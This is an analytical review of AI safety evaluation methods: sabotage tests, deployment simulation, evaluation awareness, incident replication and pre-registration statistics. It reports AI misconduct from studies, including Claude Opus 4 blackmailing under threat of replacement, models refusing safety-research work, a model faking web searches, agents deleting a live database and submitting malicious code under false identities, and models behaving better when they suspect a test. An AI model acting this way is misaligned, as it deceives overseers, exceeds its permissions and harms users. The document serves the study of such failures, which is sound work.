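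The UK AI Security Institute placed four models in a simulated AI company as coding assistants and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, how independently the model worked and whether it faced replacement. The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports no confirmed sabotage. However, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research, citing reasons such as concerns about its direction.

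Under threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in nearly every run, but the preview of Opus 4.5 committed no confirmed sabotage. This does not show that the effect of the threat failed to carry over, because the newer model may have been safer, models may be less inclined to sabotage research than to blackmail, or the institute's scenarios may have left more acceptable ways to respond. Running both models in both environments would separate the first explanation from the other two.

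### What no sabotage in one suite shows about another

The refusals make the institute's finding of no sabotage harder to interpret. A model that refuses a task has not sabotaged it, but the run provides no evidence about what the model would do if it accepted. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and completes the other 40 honestly. Even if those 40 runs were independent, the model could still plausibly sabotage about 7% of the tasks it accepts. A second suite of tasks that the model seldom refuses could then reveal sabotage that the first was unlikely to detect.

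The institute also lists limited coverage of scenarios as a weakness. If a suite contains 20 independently chosen scenarios and none leads to sabotage, up to 14% of similar scenarios could still lead to it reliably. This limit doesn't apply to a suite with different kinds of work or different pressures. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, adds further doubt because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

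A finding of no unsanctioned behaviour can also depend on details of the test's design. Järviniemi and colleagues, also at the institute, usually saw such behaviour only after they altered their environments.

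## Do test results predict failures in real use?

Two tests can agree with each other without either one predicting how a model will behave in real use. A more direct check is to forecast a failure rate before a model's release and measure the real rate afterwards. OpenAI has tried this with its GPT-5 models using deployment simulation, in which a new model writes its own replies in real past conversations.

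Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
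3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a recipe and then for its calorie count. The researchers would keep both requests and the recipe, discard GPT-5.2's calorie count and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. The method stops at that reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to it. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

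The study tracked 20 kinds of fault, from harassment to falsely claiming to have finished a task, and used another GPT-5 model as the grader. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so it mainly represents ordinary chats.

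### The pre-registered forecasts

The team pre-registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that OpenAI chose because they had made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in as many as 0.003% of real replies.

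The first two hypotheses need a measure of accuracy. If a forecast gives a rate of $p$, and $k$ of $N$ real replies show the fault, the forecast's score is

$$-\left[\frac{k}{N}\ln p+\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

A lower score is better: the real count would be less surprising to someone who believed the forecast. For each kind of fault, the team calculated the difference in score between two forecasts, then averaged the differences. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. Challenging Prompts covered nine kinds of fault, so there are $2^9=512$ ways to assign the signs. In 24 of them, deployment simulation's average advantage was at least as large as the one the team observed, so $p$ = 24/512 = 0.047.

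That figure modestly supports the second hypothesis. The comparison with GPT-5.2's rates gave $p$ = 0.66, which does not support the first. Both figures changed considerably during the study.

| Stage | $p$ against GPT-5.2's rates | $p$ against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, after changes to the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
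| After correcting two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After GPT-5.4's release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team inspected the held-out measurements of real use until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced these forecasts, but the forecasts were no longer made entirely before the release. The team then found two errors in the figures for the comparison methods, both of which had made deployment simulation look better than it was. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result of 0.047 should not count as confirmatory. The only forecasts made entirely before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

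The scoring also gives little weight to rare faults. The simulation underestimated the rate of one fault by a factor of 21 and the rate of fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5, but the error on fabricated facts affected its score more because they were nine times as common as the other fault. A method's estimate for a rare catastrophe could therefore be far off, and the method could still score best in this comparison.

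The third hypothesis held. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. A fault with a rate of 0.003% would occur about 20 times in a sample of this size, with only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The team assumed that it would notice any new fault that occurred at least ten times. Its only evidence for this was one earlier case, in which it simulated the release of GPT-5.1 in retrospect and the audit found a fault new in that model. A new fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies would appear only about seven times and could easily go unnoticed.

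### A high correlation and a 21-fold miss

Across 20 kinds of fault and three models, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some faults are much more common than others whichever model people use. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, and GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with them at about 0.87. The forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rates for 15 of the 20 faults, compared with 13 for the old rates.

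Deployment simulation was more useful when a fault's real rate changed substantially. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Across three releases, the simulation also predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content, while Challenging Prompts predicted seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so the test could not show a change. But no one knows before a release which rates will change substantially, so a developer can't tell which forecasts to prefer to the old rates.

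The largest error was for "calculator hacking", the fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that it would fall to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. Chance can't explain the error, because the forecast drew on about 200,000 conversations, and the real rate would have produced about 70 cases in a sample of that size.

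To find the source of such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be its simulated failure rate in GPT-5.2's conversations, $r_{\text{own}}$ its simulated rate in its own conversations and $r_{\text{real}}$ its rate in real use. Then

$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{real}}}=\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{own}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{real}}}.$$

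The ratio $r_{\text{old}}/r_{\text{own}}$ measures the effect of changes in what people ask, and $r_{\text{own}}/r_{\text{real}}$ measures the effect of differences between the simulation and the product. The two errors can cancel and make the forecast right by luck, for example if using old conversations instead of new ones halves the simulated rate and an unfaithful simulation doubles it.

In the predictions that were furthest off, most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, and they have since fixed that difference.

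The assumption that failure rates are equal in matching situations was wrong by a factor of roughly eight or more for calculator hacking, even though one company ran both environments and wanted them to match. Two separately designed environments will usually differ much more.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could replace them. In their experiment with five OpenAI models, the WildChat rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 with those in real use. They also forecast the failure rates themselves, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

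The two studies overlap on three models. For these, Williams and colleagues report that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are far from precise, but the WildChat conversations were two to three years old and came from people who had agreed to publish them. Tests with WildChat even reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate.

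WildChat was much less reliable for faults involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool had returned. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these faults than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across all misalignment categories, though a few rates near zero may have produced enormous ratios. The forecasts for these faults were also significantly worse on a score that allows for small counts, so the weakness is probably real even if the factor of 37 is not a good measure of it. This weakness matters because a model that can use tools has far more ways to cause a catastrophe than one that can only talk.

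### Agents and very rare failures

An agent's work is harder to simulate than a chat. The agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and each result depends on the state of systems outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the simulation is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools' results. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. The simulator could consult the original session, the code as it was then, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had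 all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the result, so it may have missed flaws that another judge would notice. More importantly, a simulation can look convincing and still give the wrong failure rate. However, the team found similar rates of misconduct in real and simulated sessions with GPT-5.4, which is more direct evidence that the method works.

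Even a perfect copy of the product would need a very large sample to reveal the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%, and raising it to 95% would take 30 million conversations. The rarest harmful fault they tracked in GPT-5.4 was unsafe content about self-harm, which occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies and was therefore 370 times as common as the catastrophe in their example.

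They suggest using importance sampling to draw riskier conversations more often. But if a new model has abilities that create new dangers, old conversations may not contain any request that would reveal those dangers.

### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of deployment simulation over staged tests is that the conversations look real, because most of their text is real. To measure evaluation awareness, the team showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The model correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, and misclassified about 5% of real conversations as tests.

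The judge relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it flagged came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model might recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and for any reasoning about how its work would be overseen or scored.

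| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The 26.8% figure comes almost entirely from one large test about sabotaging safety research, where the model mentioned an alignment test in 43.7% of runs. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned one. Even tests with a similar purpose may therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to make a model think about being tested.

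Suppose a model sabotages its work in 10% of runs when it thinks the situation is real, but in only 0.1% when it suspects a test. Two teams build separate test environments, and the model suspects a test in 99% of runs in each. Both teams will measure a failure rate of about 0.2%. In real use, where the model suspects a test only 5% of the time, the rate will be about 9.5%. The failure rate carries over from one test environment to the other, but the rate in real use is nearly 50 times as high.

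It is unclear how closely real models resemble this one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that adding or removing statements about being tested had little effect on the answers of open models. But Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert misconduct, and Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. These results may all be correct, since the studies used different models and tests.

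Most of this evidence concerns awareness of being tested that a model puts into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that learning about evaluations in training may make a model behave more safely even when its reasoning never mentions a test, so searching the reasoning would not reveal the effect.

Developers can also examine a model's internals. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising tests had prevented some misconduct, although suppressing a feature may also change other aspects of a model's behaviour.

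According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Deployment simulation avoids most of the clues that a model is being tested, but it can't replace staged tests. Ordinary conversations hardly ever give a model the chance to sabotage a laboratory or launch a weapon, so someone has to stage such a chance to find out what the model would do. Models recognise staged situations as tests most easily.

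### Rebuilding real incidents

Researchers can also start from harm that has already happened and try to reproduce it in a test. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built a system for this called ROGUE-AI, which turns public reports about AI agents into simulated environments that run offline.

In one of these incidents, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. According to the report, this happened because development work shared a database with the live site. In the rebuilt version, the agent has to fix a bug, and it wipes the live records if it checks its fix by running the usual tests. A matched control is the same except that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions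 with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

If $H$ is the hazard that a report blames and $h$ is the harm, the comparison estimates

$$P(h\mid do(H))-P(h\mid do(\text{not }H)),$$

where "do" means that the researchers added or removed the hazard themselves instead of observing where it happened to occur. Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications from 96 incidents and ran five current models three times in each condition. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of control sessions.

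ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, which is the abstract's main figure. A replication counted as successful if even one session with the hazard ended in the reported harm, and the 89% includes further attempts after the main runs.

| Stage | Replications newly reproduced | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs with five current models | 57 | 53% |
| Older or weaker models, with no changes | 23 | 74% |
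| Further rounds, after changes to the replication | 16 | 89% |

The remaining 12 were never reproduced. The relevant figure for current models in the environments as first built is therefore 53%. The main runs showed significantly more harm with the hazard than without it in only 32 of the 108 replications (30%).

A search that continues until harm appears will usually succeed, even if the harm is rare. If a model causes harm in 2% of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once is 26% in 15 sessions and 87% in 100. Changing the environment between attempts raises the chance further. Wang and colleagues allowed only changes that gave the agent more turns, removed anything the report did not mention, or restored details it did mention. But eight replications succeeded only after the builders added a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the interface displayed images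 automatically.

In five of the revised replications, the older model GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in 5 to 10 of 10 sessions each, but in none of 100 control sessions. The controls had received the same changes, so the hazard clearly caused the harm in those five environments.

This shows that the cause named in a report can lead to the reported harm in at least one plausible environment. It doesn't show that the same thing happened in the original incident, or how often it happens in use. It also doesn't show whether a tester who had never read the report would have thought to include the hazard, which they would have to do to predict the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues also revised their environments until misconduct appeared, but ROGUE-AI's environments had to stay close to real events, which left less freedom to revise them.

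In one small experiment that comes close to comparing separately designed environments, a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records without seeing the existing versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 sessions in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the existing ones, so the overall rate carried over. Harm either occurred in both versions or in neither for only 6 of the 11 incidents, but with three sessions per version, about 6 matches would be expected even if both versions of every incident had a failure rate of one in three. It would take many more sessions to learn whether the same incidents produce harm in both versions.

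Differences between the incident replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. Tests that leave out a hazard will therefore tend to miss the harm, whichever model a developer examines.

The tests researchers write may leave out many such hazards. Wang and colleagues found an attacker in 88 of the 89 incidents that researchers had demonstrated on real products, but in only 10 of the 72 that had harmed someone in practice. In most of the other 62, an agent doing its task had overlooked an ordinary danger, such as the shared database. Public reports are not a random sample of failures, but the contrast is large.

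The researchers also ran ten of the rebuilt incidents in two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Each agent caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, compared with 3 and 4 of 30 when the same models ran in the researchers' own software. All the harm in the commercial agents came from one incident, in which the agent deleted files after copying only empty placeholders for them. That failure carried over to the commercial products, but the other nine incidents produced too little harm to compare.

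### A test on the live internet

AI agents can also act against real targets during a test. In July 2026, while comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

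Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These counts don't give reliable failure rates, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some prompts also contained mistakes that made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but agents went beyond the task in some correctly configured runs too.

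AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Evaluation awareness can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave better than it would in real use if it suspects it is being tested, or worse if it mistakes real people for part of an exercise.

Experts disagree about what the incident implies for other settings. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In her view, much of the behaviour came from the task and the permissive set-up, so it may not recur elsewhere. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, thinks similar behaviour in models from several developers suggests a persistent problem rather than a quirk of one company's training.

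Hobbhahn's argument is good evidence that the behaviour isn't caused by a single company's training methods. But the two companies' models had the same task, open internet access and no filters in the test, so the fact that both behaved this way can't show that they would do so in a different environment. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

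## How should a test of carry-over be designed and pre-registered?

Finding out whether rare catastrophic failures carry over from one test environment to another requires an experiment designed for that purpose. Most comparisons so far were unplanned. Two teams measured something similar, and a reader compared their results afterwards. A reader who already knows the results can choose definitions that make them agree or disagree.

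### Choices that can produce agreement

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 choices that an experimenter can adjust until the expected result appears. Pre-registration prevents this by fixing them in advance. The table shows how six of these choices could make the blackouts on the invented power grid seem to carry over to the chemical plant.

| Choice | How it could produce agreement |
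|---|---|
| Which models to report | Leave out the model whose rank changed |
| Wording of the prompts | Reword the plant's instructions until a catastrophe occurs |
| Limits on time and tokens | Allow longer runs at the plant than on the grid |
| Treatment of refusals | Exclude them only where they lower the failure rate |
| Definition of the outcome | Widen it until both environments contain an example |
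| Number of runs | Stop as soon as the plant produces its first catastrophe |

People can do all of this in good faith. A researcher who rewords an unclear instruction improves the environment, but biases the result if they would have kept the original wording had the failure already appeared.

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested nine language models for anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it. Varying the prompts, anchors, questions and treatment of outliers gave 2,430 combinations. Some combinations showed a stronger effect than people usually do, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that all displayed human-like anchoring and presented this as a general finding.

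Even formatting can change a result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* reports an experiment using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Changing only the layout of the model's persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another model's by one point.

In psychology, where pre-registration is now common, one large project repeated a set of published studies. Significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. Vaccaro thinks experiments with AI agents are even more prone to this problem, because another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies.

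### A plan for two teams

The grid and plant teams first need a definition of catastrophe that they can score in both environments. "Blackout" doesn't apply to a chemical plant, and "serious harm" leaves too much to the scorer's judgment. The teams might count a run as a catastrophe if the model disables or deceives a safeguard and the simulation then reaches a state from which no available action restores normal operation. Each team writes down which variables in its simulation correspond to each part of the definition, and a program checks them after every run. Someone who has seen no results confirms that the two versions are equally strict. Both teams should also report how often an agent that acts at random causes a catastrophe, because this rate differed enormously between the wargames.

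The second team builds the plant without seeing the grid's prompts, transcripts or results. It needs only the definition, the length of a run and the condition to vary, which is a fixed output target. It shouldn't know which model did worst on the grid, since it might then unintentionally write scenarios that make the same model fail. If both teams use the same language model to draft their scenarios, the scenarios will have some of the similarities that separating the teams was meant to prevent, so the record should also name the tools each team used.

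The second team may have to adjust its plant, because a plant in which no model causes a catastrophe can't be used to rank models. Vaccaro's template allows for this with staged registration, in which researchers state in advance what they will do after each possible pilot result. The team could commit to doubling the length of its runs, at most twice, if 200 pilot runs produce no catastrophe. It should pilot on a model outside the main comparison, since otherwise it will tune the plant to the weaknesses of the models it is about to test.

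The teams then fix the exact model versions, the settings, how they will treat refusals and the number of runs. Providers can change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends recording the date of access too. Running both environments in alternating batches over the same weeks keeps the teams from mistaking such a change for an effect of the environment.

Rare failures make the stopping rule especially important. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and a team stops at its first failure and divides one by the number of runs. If $N$ is the number of runs it takes, the average result is

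$$E\left[\frac{1}{N}\right]=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}\approx 4.7\%$$

for $p$ = 1%, nearly five times the true rate. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this.

Next, the teams record a prediction for each kind of carry-over, along with the result that would count against it.

| What might carry over | Prediction for the plant | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of failure | Catastrophes that begin with a defeated safeguard occur in at least three scenarios | None in 3,000 runs spread over 300 scenarios |
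| The order of the models | A fails more often than C | C fails more often than A, by more than chance would explain |
| The rate | The odds of catastrophe are within a factor of three of the grid's | The whole 90% interval lies outside that range |
| The conditions | An output target at least doubles the odds | The whole 90% interval lies below two |

The prediction about order leaves out model B because the teams would need more than 4,000 runs of each model to tell B from C reliably. Three models are also too few to test a complete ranking, since two unrelated rankings of three models match one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five models.

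Many results will fall between the last two columns, and the plan should call them indeterminate. Cao (2026) needed this third verdict in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, a study of software that predicts partway through a coding agent's run whether the run will succeed. On one benchmark, the software's confidence was badly wrong in two particular cases, and both errors persisted under every check. In a pre-registered test on a second benchmark, one error did not meet the criterion for persistence. In the other case, the software never became confident enough to predict success, so there were no predictions to check. Without an indeterminate category, a researcher could easily report that case as having no errors.

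Some of the plan will probably have to change, and the teams should record each change, its date and whether anyone had seen results by then. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which examines simulated groups of agents in 16 languages, describes its first study as exploratory and the next three as pre-registered, and it documents two updates to the last one after models had to be replaced. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 also changed during the study, and readers can judge the changes only because each version has a date.

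### Showing that two rates are the same

Suppose one catastrophe occurs in 100 runs in the grid environment and one in 100 runs in the plant environment. These identical results show no significant difference, but the odds of a catastrophe could still plausibly be ten times as high in one environment as in the other.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which asks whether shrinking a model changes its performance, explains that a small enough test cannot detect any difference. To show that two rates are the same, researchers therefore have to declare a margin in advance and show that the difference is smaller. If the grid and plant teams choose a factor of three, they must reject two possibilities: that the plant's odds are at least three times the grid's, and that they are at most a third of the grid's. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests. Rejecting both possibilities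 at the 5% level means that the 90% confidence interval for the odds ratio lies entirely between one-third and three.

With $a$ failures on the grid and $b$ at the plant, in $n$ runs each, the interval for the logarithm of the odds ratio is approximately

$$\ln\frac{b(n-a)}{a(n-b)}\pm1.645\sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1{n-a}+\frac1{n-b}}.$$

Ten failures in 1,000 runs on the grid and 12 in 1,000 runs at the plant give an odds ratio between about 0.6 and 2.4. The rates are therefore equivalent within a factor of three, but the data can't establish equivalence within a factor of two. If both true rates are 1%, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within a factor of three requires about 1,400 runs in each environment, and a factor of two requires about 3,600. If both rates are 0.1%, the test requires ten times as many runs.

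The margin should be a ratio when failures are rare. Gringras used a margin of two percentage points in the study of scaffolds, which makes sense for benchmarks where unsafe answers are common. With that margin, catastrophe rates of 0.1% and 1.9% would count as equivalent.

Choosing the equivalence margin after seeing the data weakens the conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that its own results would satisfy, so it claims only to have ruled out larger effects, which is a weaker claim than equivalence. One of its replications, with a sample of 33, could rule out only effects above 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

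### What fixed plans have revealed

Several recent studies that fixed their designs or predictions in advance found that only part of a result carried over.

In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ordinary jobs, such as redacting a document. For each job, an agent could choose among three programs that all produced the correct output, but one also did something forbidden, such as sending the unredacted text elsewhere. Agents ran the program that broke the rule in 27 of 60 trials when it was listed first, and never when it was listed second or third. The researchers then fixed the design and repeated the experiment. This time agents ran that program in 17 of 60 trials when it was first, 1 of 60 when it was second and none of 60 when it was third. The effect of position recurred, but it shrank from 45 percentage points to 27.5.

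Telling agents to compare all three programs reduced failures in one set of tasks, but the benefit did not clearly carry over to others. In tasks that hid the harmful code at various depths, agents told to compare ran the counterfeit in 9 of 216 trials, and agents told only to deliberate ran it in 34 of 216. On two held-out kinds of task, the counts were 25 and 26 of 60, respectively. In tests with public software packages, they were 26 and 36 of 162, and the interval for the difference included zero. The effect of position persisted with the public packages, so the condition that made failure more likely carried over better than the safeguard did.

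If the trials were independent, the result on the held-out tasks is compatible with anything from a benefit of 19 percentage points to a harm of 16. That range includes the 12-point benefit seen on the earlier tasks, so the result doesn't prove that the safeguard had stopped working. But the safeguard had divided the odds of failure by about four on the earlier tasks, and the held-out result makes any reduction larger than a factor of about two implausible. Whether the benefit could have carried over therefore depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or in odds. Both are defensible, so the researchers have to choose one before they see the data.

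SINGED also shows how much a model's record of no failures can depend on the environment. Seven of the 20 models in the main comparison never ran the counterfeit when they could choose from three programs. When Xu and colleagues offered only the counterfeit, these seven models ran it in 55 of 175 trials.

Developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests, but weak tests also accept some wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this harms later performance by training the same small model twice on 250 tasks, once with about three tests per task and once with a different set of about 105. Before training, Zhang pre-registered a margin of 1.5 percentage points for the harm. The difference was 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75, which is within the margin. Zhang then pre-registered the same experiment for two more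 model families and named one of them in advance as decisive.

The broad findings held in all three families. Harm to average performance stayed within the margin, and a quick check of the tests before training predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs. In the first family, the model trained on weak tests also improved less on new tasks with weak tests, but this more specific finding did not hold in the other two. One showed weak signs of the opposite, and the other had too little data to tell. Zhang had labelled this finding exploratory from the start, so readers could see that it was weaker than the others. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for only 400 steps, so even the broad findings may not hold at a larger scale.

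Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a fault in the scoring of a simulated customer-service test. To find the correct answer, the benchmark's scoring function carried out the ideal solution in the test database and never reset it. Chen's own software then read the database and credited agents with work they had not done. This raised the overall success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. Correcting the fault moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third among four agents. A fault like this can create false agreement between two environments that share it, or hide real agreement if only one has it.

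Chen also measured how often an agent stopped making progress and gave only near-empty replies. In a retail simulation, one agent did this about twice as often when the simulated customer wrote in Chinese instead of English (13.2% of runs compared with 6.5%). In an airline simulation the effect reversed, with 4.3% of runs in Chinese and 9.7% in English. Chen had pre-registered how to interpret either outcome, so limited the earlier finding to the retail simulation instead of looking for a new explanation that would fit both results.

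The airline experiment was also supposed to include an agent from another company. That agent never stalled in 120 pilot runs, so Chen dropped it under a pre-registered rule and reported that validation with an independent model remains open. The rule saved money, but a study of carry-over should be careful about adopting a similar one. After 120 clean runs, the true rate could still be 2.5%. More importantly, a team that drops every model without a failure keeps only the models in which the failure recurred.

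### Planting a known failure

If no catastrophes occur at the plant, the models may behave safely there, or the plant may be unable to reveal the failure. A positive control, a case in which the failure is known to be present, helps distinguish these explanations.

The simplest control is a script that carries out the harmful actions at the plant, to check that the scoring recognises them. For a more demanding control, the teams could train a copy of model A to switch off protective systems in 20% of its runs on the grid. They would then run the copy 50 times at the plant, without telling the people who review the results. If the copy fails at the same rate there, the chance of seeing no failures is about 1 in 70,000. Seeing none would therefore suggest that the model has no opportunity to fail in this way at the plant, or that the trained habit doesn't extend to chemical plants.

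*SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of methods that control a model by altering its internal activations, treats a negative result as uninterpretable until a control shows that the test can be passed. Three of its four controls passed, though none remained convincing under a stricter analysis. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers went further by inserting two signals that should give readings of 4 and 2, and their instrument measured 4.00 and 2.00. The grid and plant teams could insert failures at rates of 1% and 0.1%, then check whether their estimates recover those rates.

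The teams also need negative controls, which are runs known to be harmless. Suppose the true catastrophe rate is 0.1% and the scoring program wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs. About five in six flagged runs will then be false alarms, and results from two environments that use the same faulty program will appear to agree. When failures are this rare, people can read every flagged run.

Chen tested the scoring checks by introducing seven types of fault, and the checks detected 54 of the 57 usable combinations of fault and setting. The three misses were the same fault in three settings. The scoring program suppressed its own errors, so the relevant check recorded "not applicable". Chen points out that these figures are not a detection rate for unknown faults, because Chen built every fault.

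This doubt is even stronger for planted misconduct. A model trained to switch off safeguards may do so openly and in response to an obvious cue, while a natural failure may depend on a long chain of events or on the model's belief that nobody is watching. So detecting the planted failure is weak evidence that an environment would reveal a natural one. Failing to detect it is much stronger evidence that the environment wouldn't, because an environment that can't reveal the easy case probably can't reveal harder ones.

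### Predicting the next environment

Predicting the failure rate in a new environment takes results from several others, since two can't show how much rates vary.

Suppose five teams independently build environments and measure a model's catastrophe rates as 0.28%, 0.53%, 1%, 1.9% and 3.5%, each with so many runs that luck hardly matters. In log-odds, the average corresponds to 1% and the standard deviation is 1. If environments follow a normal distribution on this scale, a 95% prediction interval for the next one is

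$$\bar{x}\pm t_{k-1}\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1k},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average log-odds, $s$ is the standard deviation, $k$ is the number of environments and $t_{k-1}$ is a multiplier that allows for the uncertainty in $s$. For five environments the multiplier is 2.78, so the interval is $-4.60\pm3.04$. A sixth environment could therefore plausibly have a catastrophe rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 17%.

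The next table keeps the same average and standard deviation and changes only the number of environments.

| Environments | Multiplier | Plausible rate in the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | Under 0.000001% to over 99.99% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.007% to 59% |
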